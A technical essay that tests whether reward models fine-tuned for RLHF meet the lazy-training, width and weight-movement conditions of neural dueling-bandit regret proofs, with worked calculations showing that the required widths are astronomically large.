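# Do reward models train in the lazy regime? Width and weight-movement conditions in neural bandit proofs against measured fine-tuning

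## Reward models, preference bandits and lazy training

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it to score responses people preferred above those they rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Errors in the reward model carry over into the language model, which is one reason to want a mathematical guarantee on how far the learned reward is from the true one.

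Theorists have proved such guarantees for neural networks that learn from preferences, assuming that training is lazy. Training is lazy when the network is so wide, and its weights move so little, that its output behaves like a linear function of the weights. Width is the number of units in each hidden layer, and weights are the network's adjustable numbers. Reward models used in practice start from pretrained language models of finite width and may not train this way.

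### From language model to reward model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called the hidden state, for each token. Its output layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, the developer replaces the output layer with a scalar head, a small linear layer that maps the hidden state of the last token to a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) calls this the standard recipe. The last token is usually an end-of-sequence marker, and only the output at that token is used, both in training and afterwards.

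The training data are comparisons, each made up of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores r into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

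loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this as maximum-likelihood estimation. Two equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

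Published recipes are broadly similar. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a reward model that starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion weights. It is trained for one pass over the data with the AdamW optimizer, 256 comparisons per step and a learning rate (the step size) of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Longer training did not improve the results. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also reports one pass, with 64 comparisons per step and learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. For the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025), researchers trained 120 reward models, most of them from models with about 8 billion weights, at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. A single pass is short, since 60,000 comparisons take about 234 steps at 256 comparisons per step and 938 steps at 64.

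*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers scalar reward models, built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a newer generative kind that writes a critique of the response before scoring it. The proofs concern networks with a scalar output, so they don't apply to the generative kind.

### Dueling bandits and regret

In each round of a bandit problem, a learner picks an option, called an arm, and gets feedback only on that arm. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context each round, picks two arms, and gets a single noisy preference between them.

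*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai et al., 2024) analyses this problem using a neural network to estimate the reward. The true reward of an arm in its context is u(x). The learner never observes u, only preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model with u in place of r. The main algorithm picks the arm with the highest predicted reward as its first arm. For the second, it adds an uncertainty bonus to each prediction and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms that differ from the first in ways the past comparisons have not covered.

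Regret measures what the learner loses by not always picking the best arm. If x* is the best arm of the round and the learner picks x₁ and x₂, the average regret for that round is

u(x*) − ( u(x₁) + u(x₂) ) / 2

Weak regret subtracts only the better pick's value from the best arm's value. If the best arm is worth 0.9 and the two picks are worth 0.7 and 0.5, the average regret is 0.3 and the weak regret is 0.2. Regret is summed over all T rounds, and T is called the horizon.

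A useful bound on total regret is sublinear, which means it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. A learner that loses 0.1 in every round has stopped improving, and its total regret after 60,000 rounds is 6,000. If total regret grew as √T, it would be about 245 after 60,000 rounds, or 0.004 per round.

Verma and colleagues apply the setting to RLHF by treating the prompt as the context and each candidate response as an arm. This fits best in online RLHF, where developers gather new comparisons as the language model improves and an algorithm could choose which pairs to show. RLHF usually uses a fixed dataset, so nobody chooses pairs round by round and regret has no direct meaning. An intermediate result in the proof, a bound on the error in the predicted reward difference between two responses, could still carry over. The mapping also differs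 from usual practice in what is trained. Its trained network takes as input an embedding (a vector summary) from a pretrained language model, whereas training with the standard loss also updates the language model under the head.

### The linear approximation and the tangent kernel

Collect all the weights of a network into one long vector θ, with θ₀ for their values at the start of training, and write f(x; θ) for the output on input x. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each weight. The first-order expansion around the start is then

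f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) stress this distinction in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. The gap between the two sides after training is the linearization error.

The tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs:

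K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel measures how far a training step on one example moves the output on another. If the kernel for two responses is large, a gradient step that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. If it is zero, the step does not change the other score, to first order. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, for fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights, it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. At finite width, the kernel depends on the actual starting weights and changes as they move. Researchers call the kernel computed for a finite-width network the empirical neural tangent kernel.

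The term "lazy training" comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, who use it for training in which a model and its linear expansion follow nearly the same path until the algorithm stops. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restate the idea for any starting point, a pretrained one included, as two properties:

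- Linear output: the first-order expansion accounts for the change in the network's output at each step.
- Fixed gradients: the gradient at each later step is approximately what it was before training.

The second property is the stricter one, because any smooth network meets the first if its steps are small enough, however much the network changes over the whole run. The separate steps add up to a single linear model around θ₀ only if the gradients also stay nearly constant. Training in which the gradients change substantially is called feature learning, because the gradients act as the features of the linear model.

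### A network with two weights

A network with two weights, f = a·b·x, can train in either regime. Suppose the input is fixed at x = 1 and the training target is 1 above the initial output. The gradient with respect to (a, b) is (b, a), so the tangent kernel is a² + b². If the two weights start equal, gradient descent keeps them equal, and the weight changes can be worked out by hand.

| | Large start | Small start |
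|---|---|---|
| Weights a = b, before and after | 10 → 10.05 | 0.1 → 1.005 |
| Output, before and after | 100 → 101 | 0.01 → 1.01 |
| Relative weight change | 0.5% | 905% |
| Tangent kernel, before and after | 200 → 202 | 0.02 → 2.02 |
| Linear expansion at the final weights | 100.998 | 0.19 |

Starting from the large weights, a small step reaches the target, the gradients change by half a percent, and the linear expansion is off by less than 0.003. Starting from the small weights, the gradients grow tenfold on the way to the target, and the linear expansion accounts for less than a fifth of the rise in output. Choosing the step from the linear expansion in this second case would move both weights to 5.1 and give an output of 26.

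Chizat and colleagues give a ratio for predicting whether training with a squared-error loss will be lazy. The ratio is the distance between the initial output and the target, times the network's curvature (the size of its second derivative), divided by the squared length of the gradient. Training is lazy when the ratio is far below 1. It is 0.005 for the large start and 50 for the small one. Large weights don't guarantee a small ratio. If a = b = 10 and the target is 1, the distance is 99, the ratio is about 0.5, and both weights have to fall by 90%. The networks in the bandit proofs avoid such a large distance by starting with an output of exactly zero, which is close to the bounded rewards they have to fit.

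Neither case involves width. Chizat and colleagues argue that the scale of the model's output, rather than the number of its weights, makes training lazy. Under the usual scaling, widening the network is one way to make training lazy, because many weights share the required change and each moves a little. Lee and colleagues measured this in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits. As the width n grew, the relative weight change shrank as 1/n in the intermediate layers and as 1/√n in the input and output layers.

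### Why the proofs rely on laziness

The statistics of learning from noisy feedback are well understood for linear models, where the reward is a fixed set of features times an unknown weight vector. With high probability, that vector lies in an ellipsoid computed from the observations. The ellipsoid gives an error bar for the reward of every arm, which is narrow if the data cover the direction of the arm's features well and wide otherwise. A bandit algorithm uses these error bars to set its bonus for uncertainty, and adding them up over the rounds gives the regret bound. No comparable ellipsoid is available for a general neural network.

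Lazy training supplies the missing linear model, whose features are the network's gradients at initialization. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, make this argument for a learner that observes numerical rewards. They show that if the network is wide enough, some weight vector near the initial weights makes the linear expansion equal the true reward on every arm the learner will meet. A standard linear bound would still be useless, because it grows with the number of weights, which is far larger than the number of rounds T. Their bound depends instead on the effective dimension d̃, which measures how many directions of the tangent kernel matter for the data.

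Verma and colleagues adapt this to preferences. Their training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, scaled by the width, plus a proximity penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between θ and θ₀. From the penalty they derive a radius, a bound on how far the weights can travel. Their central theorem states that, with high probability and for every pair of arms on offer in a round,

| true difference − predicted difference | ≤ ν·s(x, x′) + 2ε

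Here s(x, x′) is the linear model's uncertainty about the pair, ν is a multiplier that sets the confidence level, and ε bounds the linearization error. The first term comes from the theory of linear bandits, and more data in the right directions reduce it. More data make ε larger, and only more width brings it down, which is why the theorem requires a width that grows with a high power of the number of comparisons. If the width is sufficient, the total regret is at most of order

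( √d̃/κ + B·√(λ/κ) ) · √(T·d̃)

up to logarithmic factors. B bounds the size of the true reward as the tangent kernel measures it, and κ is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that can occur, at least 0.105 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound is sublinear only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. That is not among the theorem's conditions, and Verma and colleagues assume it separately when they call the regret sublinear.

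Lazy training may not be desirable outside the proofs. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks lost accuracy when forced into the lazy regime, and concluded that this regime was unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe a variant of their algorithm that trains only the linear expansion. Its regret bound is comparable, but they expect the full network to do better in practice. If they are right, neural networks are useful partly because they depart from linearity, and the proofs have to keep that departure small.

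### A worked reward model

The conditions can be tested on a reward model with width 4,096 and 32 layers, trained on 60,000 comparisons with a penalty of λ = 1. The width and depth are those of Llama 3.1 8B, whose instruction-tuned version is among the starting models in *RewardBench 2*. Verma and colleagues use the same λ in their experiments. It also meets their requirement that λ exceed κ, since the slope of σ is never above one quarter.

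Putting these numbers into the theorems means treating the language model, a transformer, as a fully connected network, in which each layer is one matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity. A transformer also has attention between tokens, several matrices per layer, normalization, and connections that skip layers. Malladi and colleagues take the transformer's counterpart to width to be its embedding dimension, the length of the hidden-state vector, which is 4,096 here. The match is loose, since a fully connected network with 32 layers of this width has about half a billion weights and the transformer has eight billion. The results therefore give orders of magnitude at best.

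### Four properties to keep apart

Small weight change and laziness are different properties, though discussions of fine-tuning often treat them as the same. Weight change is a distance, usually the length of the weight update divided by the length of the initial weight vector. Laziness concerns whether the network's output stays close to its linear expansion in the weights, and neither property implies the other. Lee and colleagues note that if only the last layer trains, the network and its linear expansion are identical however far that layer moves. Conversely, a small weight change can break linearity. For the one-weight function sin(1000w), moving w from 1 to 1.00314, a change of 0.3%, reverses the sign of the gradient.

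Low intrinsic dimension means that training succeeds even when the weights can move only along a few random directions through the starting point. The two-weight network has this property at its small starting point, (0.1, 0.1), even though the linear expansion fails badly there. About half of all straight lines through that point contain a point that hits the target. Low rank means that the update to a weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices, as in the low-rank adapters (LoRA) that many developers train instead of the full weights. Such an update can be of any size, and the output need not be linear in it.

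## How far the proofs let the weights move

The proofs limit the distance between the trained and initial weights in two ways. A penalty in the training loss bounds how far the weights move, and the lemmas used to treat the network as nearly linear hold only for weights very close to their initial values. The regret guarantee holds only if the weights stay within the distance the lemmas allow. All figures below for the worked reward model are calculated from the published formulas and do not appear in the papers.

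### The radius, step by step

Written out, the training loss of Verma and colleagues after t comparisons is

L(θ) = −(1/m) Σ log σ( score of preferred − score of rejected ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

where m is the width and the sum runs over the comparisons so far. Four steps turn this loss into a bound on the distance to the trained weights θ_t.

1. The comparison term is never negative, because σ is always below 1. The penalty alone is therefore at most the whole loss: (λ/2)·‖θ_t − θ₀‖² ≤ L(θ_t).
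2. Training minimizes the loss, so L(θ_t) ≤ L(θ₀).
3. At θ₀ the penalty is zero. The network also outputs zero for every input there, so each comparison contributes −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.69. Hence L(θ₀) ≤ t·log 2/m.
4. Chaining the inequalities and solving for the distance gives ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2·log 2)·√(t/(mλ)), which is about 1.18·√(t/(mλ)).

Verma and colleagues replace log 2 with 1, which makes the factor √2, and then round it up to 2. Their published radius is

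‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2·√( t/(mλ) )

For the worked reward model, with t = 60,000, m = 4,096 and λ = 1, the published radius is 7.7. Keeping log 2 in the bound lowers it to 4.5. This is still loose, because it assumes that training converts the entire starting loss into penalty. If the average comparison loss is still 0.5 at the end of training, the penalty can be at most 0.19 per comparison, which limits the distance to 2.4.

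### What the derivation assumes

Each input consists of two copies of the same vector, and each hidden layer consists of two identical halves with no connections between them. The network outputs zero at the start because the output layer gives the halves opposite signs. The radius depends only weakly on this zero output. If the average starting loss is ℓ₀ instead of log 2, the same proof steps give a radius of √(2ℓ₀)·√(t/(mλ)), and the published radius covers any ℓ₀ up to 2. For example, a reward model with a random scalar head might start with score gaps of size 1, half of them in the wrong direction, which would make ℓ₀ 0.81.

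The second premise is that training minimizes the loss. For the radius alone, the total loss only has to end no higher than it started, which a developer could check by evaluating it twice. To build their error bars in the rest of the proof, Verma and colleagues also need the gradient of the loss to be exactly zero at the trained weights.

The third premise is that λ is above zero, since the last step divides by it.

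The argument does not depend on the architecture, random weights or a large width. The width appears in the radius only because the loss divides the comparison term by m. Multiplying the whole loss by m leaves its minimizer unchanged and turns the penalty into (mλ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖², so at a fixed λ a wider network is penalized more strongly for moving away from its starting weights. When the loss is averaged over comparisons, as is usual in reward-model training, λ = 1 in the worked model corresponds to a penalty of 0.034·‖θ − θ₀‖².

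### The same radius for squared error

Zhou and colleagues derive the same radius, 2·√(t/(mλ)), for numerical rewards and a squared-error loss, but their proof is longer because they follow gradient descent step by step and do not assume that it finds the minimizer. They compare the network with its linear expansion, trained on the same data with the same step size. The penalty keeps the linear model's weights within √(t/(mλ)) of their starting values, by essentially the argument above. They then show that the network's weights stay within another √(t/(mλ)) of the linear model's weights, and the sum of the two distances gives the radius.

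This second part needs a wide network. It assumes that the weights stay inside the radius and that the radius is small enough for the linearity lemmas to apply, then confirms that the weights do stay inside. This proof of the radius therefore presupposes near-linearity. The four-step argument doesn't, and it also works for squared error. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the starting loss is at most t/2, and any training that ends below the starting loss leaves the weights within √(t/(mλ)) of their starting values.

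With the longer argument, Zhou and colleagues show that the weights end up close to the solution of a penalized linear regression on the initial gradients. The regret bound depends on this. Bounding only the distance the weights move from initialization would not be enough, because a ball of radius 7.7 in a space with half a billion dimensions contains many different networks.

### From a distance to a percentage

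Whether 7.7 is a long way depends on the length of the initial weight vector. Zhou and colleagues draw the weights in the two halves of each hidden layer from a Gaussian distribution with variance 4/m and set the weights between the halves to zero. Each half has (m/2)² weights, so its expected squared norm is m, and a layer's is 2m. A network with L layers has L − 2 such square matrices. The input and output layers add little, so the squared norm of the whole vector is about 2m(L − 2). Dividing the radius by the norm gives the relative weight change that the penalty permits:

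2·√(t/(mλ)) / √(2m(L − 2)) = √( 2t/(λ(L − 2)) ) / m

The reward model in the worked example has an initial weight norm of about 496, so the radius allows a relative change of 1.5%. Doubling the width halves this percentage, and quadrupling the number of comparisons doubles it. Lee and colleagues measured the same dependence on width in intermediate layers.

The 1.5% limit applies to the network as a whole. Spread evenly over all half a billion weights, it comes to about 0.0003 per weight, compared with a typical nonzero starting weight of about 0.03. The bound also allows uneven changes. If all the movement took place in a single hidden layer, which has a norm of about 91, that layer could change by 8.5%. The output layer has a norm of only 1.4, so it could move by more than five times that amount.

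These percentages describe a network with this particular random start. A pretrained language model has a different initial norm, which has to be measured.

### Why the radius does not establish laziness

The same four steps would work for a network whose output is sharply nonlinear in its weights. For example, sin(1000w) is far from linear in w, but it obeys the same inequality if w starts where the sine is zero. The penalty keeps the radius small, but laziness also requires the output to be nearly linear in the weights within that radius.

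The radius also allows the output to change a lot. By a lemma that Zhou and colleagues use, the length of the output's gradient is at most a constant times √(mL). Multiplying this bound by the radius gives the largest change in a score that the linear expansion could produce. That change is 2·√(tL/λ) times the constant, which does not depend on the width. With the constant set to 1, the worked model could move a score by about 2,800, although the true rewards lie between −1 and 1. Widening the network keeps the weights closer to their starting values, but by this calculation it does not tighten the limit on what the network can learn.

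### The distance to the ideal weights

The proofs also need a bound on the distance to θ*, the weight vector near the start at which the linear expansion equals the true reward on every arm. Zhou and colleagues construct θ* by taking the shortest such move from θ₀, and bound its length:

‖θ* − θ₀‖ ≤ B/√m

B is the same constant as in the regret bound. The factor 1/√m reflects the length of the gradients. Zhou and colleagues multiply the network's output by √m, so the gradients have a length of order √m and a movement of order 1/√m is enough to change a score by 1. (Verma and colleagues leave this multiplier out of their formula for the network, but the lemmas they borrow depend on it.)

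In the worked model √m is 64, so a reward with B = 1 lies within 0.016 of the starting point, about 500 times closer than the radius. B stays bounded as comparisons accumulate if the tangent kernel can represent the reward function with a finite norm. Otherwise B can grow with the data. The proofs require the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the kernel matrix over all arms to be above zero, which rules out arms whose gradients are linearly dependent. For two arms per round and rewards between −1 and 1, this condition alone guarantees only that the distance is at most 7.7/√λ₀. That bound becomes very large when λ₀ is tiny, which happens when two responses have nearly the same gradient.

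The vector θ* is a tool for the analysis, and Zhou and colleagues caution that it is not a true parameter of the reward function. The actual network, evaluated at θ*, reproduces the rewards only as far as its linear expansion is accurate there.

### How close the weights must stay for the lemmas to hold

For that accuracy the proofs rely on lemmas from earlier work on wide networks. Two of them correspond to the two properties of lazy training, linear output and fixed gradients. Both hold with high probability over the random initial weights, for all weights within a distance τ of the start. The linear-output lemma bounds the linearization error:

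| output − linear expansion | ≤ C·τ^(4/3)·L³·√(m·log m)

The fixed-gradient lemma bounds the relative change in the gradient:

‖∇f(x; θ) − ∇f(x; θ₀)‖ / ‖∇f(x; θ₀)‖ ≤ C·τ^(1/3)·L³·√(log m)

C stands for constants that differ from line to line and whose values the papers do not give. The bounds can hold only near the initial weights because the networks use ReLU units, which leave a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Moving the weights changes the sign of some units' inputs, and each sign change alters the gradient. In a deep network, these changes also affect the layers above, which is why high powers of the depth L appear in the bounds.

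The appendix of Zhou and colleagues states the admissible distances. The linear-output lemma requires

τ ≤ C·L⁻⁶·(log m)^(−3/2)

and the fixed-gradient lemma requires τ ≤ C·L^(−9/2)·(log m)⁻³. The limit with L⁻⁶ is the stricter one when the depth exceeds log m, and here 32 exceeds 8.3.

*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to check the exponents. Its algorithm chooses arms by sampling plausible rewards, but uses the same initialization and penalty. Requiring 2·√(T/(mλ)) to be at most the L⁻⁶ limit and squaring both sides gives m/(log m)³ ≥ C·T·L¹²/λ, and exactly this term appears among the paper's width conditions. Verma and colleagues say that their radius meets the requirement, but they don't show the calculation. For ordinary values of λ, their claim does follow from their own, much stronger width conditions, up to the constants.

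For the worked reward model, with every constant set to 1, the distances are as follows.

| | Distance from the initial weights | Divided by the initial norm |
|---|---|---|
| Radius from the penalty | 7.7 | 0.015 |
| Ideal weights, if B = 1 | 0.016 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Limit of the fixed-gradient lemma | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Limit of the linear-output lemma | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The radius exceeds the strictest limit by a factor of about 2 × 10¹¹, so an unknown constant would have to be that large for the radius to fit within the limit. Even the ideal weights are far outside it. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring values near 0.03, a typical weight, are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so the smallest possible change to one such weight would already exceed the limit.

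The lemmas also set a lower limit on τ, and this limit shrinks as the network widens. It usually doesn't matter, because a lemma that covers a ball of some size also covers the smaller distances inside it. But at 4,096 units, the lower limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ (with two arms per round and a failure probability of 5%), far above the upper limit. No τ satisfies both, so the lemmas don't apply to a network of this shape. With the constants at 1, the two limits meet only at a width of about 12 million.

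The error formulas give no useful guarantee even if they are applied outside the admissible range. At the radius of 7.7, the linear-output formula allows an error of about 9 × 10⁷. Reducing that to 0.01 would require a distance below 3 × 10⁻⁷. The gradient formula is weaker still, because keeping the gradients within 10% of their initial values would require a distance of about 10⁻¹⁸.

Substituting the radius into the linear-output bound gives an error proportional to (t/λ)^(2/3), which matches Zhou and colleagues. Verma and colleagues write (t/λ)^(4/3), which is still a valid upper bound when t is larger than λ, but it is looser than necessary and raises the width they require.

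Depth accounts for much of the gap, but even for a network with L = 2 and the same width, the radius exceeds the limit of about 7 × 10⁻⁴ by a factor of 12,000.

A network that misses the limit may still be close to linear and may still learn well, because the lemmas give only sufficient conditions, with worst-case exponents. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, stopped training after 1,000 rounds, and tried values of λ no larger than 1. Under the theoretical penalty, the radius would be at least 6.3, while the limit with constants set to 1 is 0.0016. Their algorithm was nevertheless among the best on all six datasets. They attribute the discrepancy between theory and practice to the limits of current tangent-kernel theory. Good performance is not evidence of laziness, since a network that learns new features could do just as well.

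### Training without the penalty

The standard loss for reward models does not penalize distance from the initial weights. With λ = 0, the left side of the first inequality is zero for any weights, so the derivation gives no bound. The bound is already loose at small positive λ, because the radius grows as 1/√λ. In the worked model, it allows the weights to move by 242, about half their initial norm, at λ = 0.001, and by more than the entire norm below λ = 0.00024.

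Removing the penalty can also undermine the second premise. If the network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights of its output layer doubles every score gap and lowers the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer to zero, but the loss never reaches it, so no minimizer exists and training forever would push the weights to infinity. In practice, the weights stay finite because training stops.

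Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so it is a poor substitute for a pull towards θ₀. Verma and colleagues use it in their experiments, replacing the theoretical penalty (mλ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖² with λ‖θ‖². With this penalty, the four steps limit the length of the trained weight vector but hardly limit its direction. For the worked model, the bound on the distance from the start is about 1,030, more than twice the initial norm.

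A short training run does limit movement, for reasons unrelated to the loss. AdamW, the optimizer in the *Nemotron-Cascade* recipe, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. The recipe's learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the worked model takes 234 steps. If each weight moved in the same direction at every step, the half a billion weights together would move a distance of about 10.5, or 2.1% of the initial norm. This is a rough ceiling, and actual steps partly cancel. It is close to the 1.5% that the penalty would allow, but it depends on width in the opposite way. At a fixed learning rate and number of steps, the ceiling on relative change grows as √m, while the proofs need it to shrink as 1/m. A single full-sized step could move the weights by about 0.04, a billion times the limit in the linear-output lemma.

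## How wide the network must be

Widening the network shrinks the radius, so the trained weights of a wide enough network stay inside the range where the linearity lemmas hold. The regret bound also requires the linearization error to be small enough to add almost nothing to the regret even after T rounds, which is why the published width conditions contain high powers of T. As before, the figures for the worked reward model are calculated from the published formulas, with every unspecified constant set to 1.

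### Where the powers of T come from

The linear-output lemma bounds the linearization error by C·τ^(4/3)·L³·√(m·log m), where τ is the distance from the initial weights. A width condition follows by substitution.

1. Insert the radius, τ = 2·√(T/(mλ)). The factor τ^(4/3) is then proportional to (T/λ)^(2/3)·m^(−2/3). Multiplying by √m leaves m^(−1/6), so the error is ε = C·(T/λ)^(2/3)·L³·√(log m)·m^(−1/6).
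2. Add the errors up over the rounds. In the regret proof of Verma and colleagues they contribute at most 6Tε, and the theorem requires this total to be at most 1. Up to a constant, ε must therefore be below 1/T.
3. Solve for the width: m^(1/6) ≥ C·T^(5/3)·λ^(−2/3)·L³·√(log m).
4. Raise both sides to the sixth power: m/(log m)³ ≥ C·T¹⁰·L¹⁸/λ⁴.

Halving the error requires a network 64 times as wide because two effects nearly cancel. The radius shrinks as 1/√m, but the gradients have a length of order √m, so moving the weights the same distance causes more error in a wider network.

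The number of comparisons, T, affects the required width in two ways. More comparisons let the weights move further, which contributes a factor of T^(2/3), and they add rounds over which errors accumulate, which contributes a factor of T. The product, T^(5/3), is raised to the sixth power, giving T^10. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore multiplies the required width by 1,024. Doubling the depth multiplies it by about 262,000.

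At the worked model's radius, the lemma's formula allows an error of about 9 × 10⁷, but the regret proof requires an error of at most 1/60,000. The error must therefore fall by a factor of about 5 × 10¹². This requires the width to increase by the sixth power of that factor, or about 3 × 10⁷⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### The published conditions

Verma and colleagues get T¹⁴ instead of T¹⁰ because they print the looser (t/λ)^(4/3) where substituting the radius gives (t/λ)^(2/3). Summed over the rounds, the printed version gives T^(7/3), whose sixth power is T¹⁴. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (Bae and Lee, 2026) uses the same network and the same kind of penalty for yes-or-no feedback on a single arm. Its corresponding error term has t^(2/3), which matches the direct substitution. A similar slip in Verma and colleagues' gradient lemma, (t/λ)^(1/3) in place of (t/λ)^(1/6), turns a T⁷ into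 a T⁸.

The table lists the conditions by the step of the proof that needs them. Every row except the first gives a lower limit on m/(log m)³, so the width m must be six to eight orders of magnitude larger than that limit. "Implied" marks a condition that the paper does not state but that follows from requiring an error term in its regret bound to be at most 1. The factor 4⁶ arises because the largest slope of σ is one quarter.

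| Step in the proof | Published or implied | After tightening | Worked model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear expansion fits the reward (all three papers) | T⁴K⁴L⁶·log(T²K²L/δ)/λ₀⁴ | unchanged | 7 × 10³⁰ if λ₀ = 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues: weights stay near the linear model's | T⁷L²¹/λ⁷ | unchanged | 10⁶⁵ |
| Zhou and colleagues: linearization error in the regret | T¹⁶L¹⁸/λ⁴ (implied) | T¹⁰L¹⁸/λ⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁰³, 7 × 10⁷⁴ |
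| Zhou and colleagues: gap to the linear model, in the regret | T¹⁹L²⁷/λ¹³ (implied) | T¹⁶L²⁴/λ¹³ | 3 × 10¹³¹, 4 × 10¹¹² |
| Verma and colleagues: gradient change, in the error bars | T⁸L²¹/(κ³λ⁵) | T⁷L²¹/(κ³λ⁴) | 6 × 10⁷², 10⁶⁸ |
| Verma and colleagues: linearization error in the error bars | T¹⁴L²¹/(4⁶κ³λ¹¹) | T¹⁰L²¹/(4⁶κ³λ⁷) | 7 × 10⁹⁷, 5 × 10⁷⁸ |
| Verma and colleagues: linearization error in the regret | T¹⁴L¹⁸/λ⁸ | T¹⁰L¹⁸/λ⁴ | 10⁹⁴, 7 × 10⁷⁴ |
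| Bae and Lee: linearization error in the regret | T¹⁰L¹⁸/(4⁶λ⁴) (implied) | unchanged | 2 × 10⁷¹ |

The condition in the first row comes instead from the difference between the kernel matrix computed from the actual random weights at finite width and its infinite-width limit. Zhou and colleagues use a lemma that bounds this difference by T·K·e when the width is of order L⁶/e⁴, up to a logarithm, where K is the number of arms per round and e is a precision they can choose. For the finite matrix to remain invertible, the difference must be at most half the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the limiting matrix. This gives e = λ₀/(2TK), so the required width scales with T⁴K⁴/λ₀⁴. Offering 16 candidate responses per prompt instead of 2 would multiply this width by 4,096.

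The error bars in Verma and colleagues' proof depend on linearity at every past comparison. The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero at the trained weights, then replaces the trained network's outputs and gradients with those of the linear expansion. Each replacement adds an error for every comparison in the training data, so the linearization error accumulates over up to T comparisons, and T·T^(2/3) again leads to T¹⁰. The length of the gradients contributes another factor of √L, which raises L¹⁸ to L²¹. For the worked model, this condition is stricter than the one from the regret.

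Zhou and colleagues state a width condition of T⁷ in their lemmas, but their theorem only requires m to be polynomial in the other quantities, and its proof ends with "for sufficiently large m". How large m must be depends on the leftover error terms. One of them contains T^(8/3), which implies a width of T¹⁶. That exponent seems too high, because the proof appears to count the sum over rounds twice. Its bound for a single round already contains T^(5/3), which is what direct substitution gives for all rounds together, and the last step multiplies it by T again. Without that extra factor, T¹⁰ is enough.

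Another leftover term measures how far the trained weights end up from the linear model's solution, and it requires the width to grow as T¹⁹. Zhou and colleagues derive this term by multiplying a distance by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, but the square root of that eigenvalue would suffice and would lower the exponent to 16. The other proofs either avoid the term by assuming that training minimizes the loss exactly or must control it another way, so Bae and Lee's theorem needs at least the T¹⁰ shown in the table.

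### What the conditions mean for the worked reward model

The T¹⁴L¹⁸ condition requires the worked model to have a width of about 10⁹⁴, or 10¹⁰¹ with the logarithmic factors included. With the exponent corrected to T¹⁰, the width is about 10⁷⁵ without those factors and 10⁸² with them, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Solving the formulas for T gives the number of comparisons that a given width allows. Without the depth and logarithmic factors, a width of 4,096 allows 1.8 comparisons under T¹⁴ and 2.3 under T¹⁰. Including the factor L¹⁸ reduces both numbers to below one, even for a network with only two layers of weights. Doubling the width allows only 5% more comparisons under T¹⁴ and 7% more under T¹⁰.

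Depth accounts for about 22 of the 75 orders of magnitude, so a network with two layers of weights would still need a width of about 10⁵³ for 60,000 comparisons.

The unknown constants matter more here than usual because the constant in the linear-output lemma is also raised to the sixth power. If it were 0.01 instead of 1, the required width would fall by a factor of 10¹². For a width of 4,096 to be enough, the constant would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹³.

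The condition for fitting the reward is the mildest in the table, but it requires an impractical width even in the most favourable case. For the networks in these proofs, the diagonal entries of the limiting kernel matrix all equal (L + 1)/2, which is 16.5 at 32 layers. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the average of these entries, so it is at most 16.5, and it reaches that value only if the gradients of all the responses are orthogonal. Even then, the required width is about 9 × 10²⁵. Each tenfold decrease in the eigenvalue increases the required width by a factor of 10,000.

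### The widths used in the experiments

The same papers used small networks in their experiments. Zhou and colleagues used a width of 20 over 10,000 rounds for artificial reward functions, where T¹⁰L¹⁸ is about 3 × 10⁴⁵, and a width of 100 over 15,000 rounds for real datasets. Verma and colleagues used two hidden layers of 50 units, and Bae and Lee used a width of 20 over 2,000 rounds.

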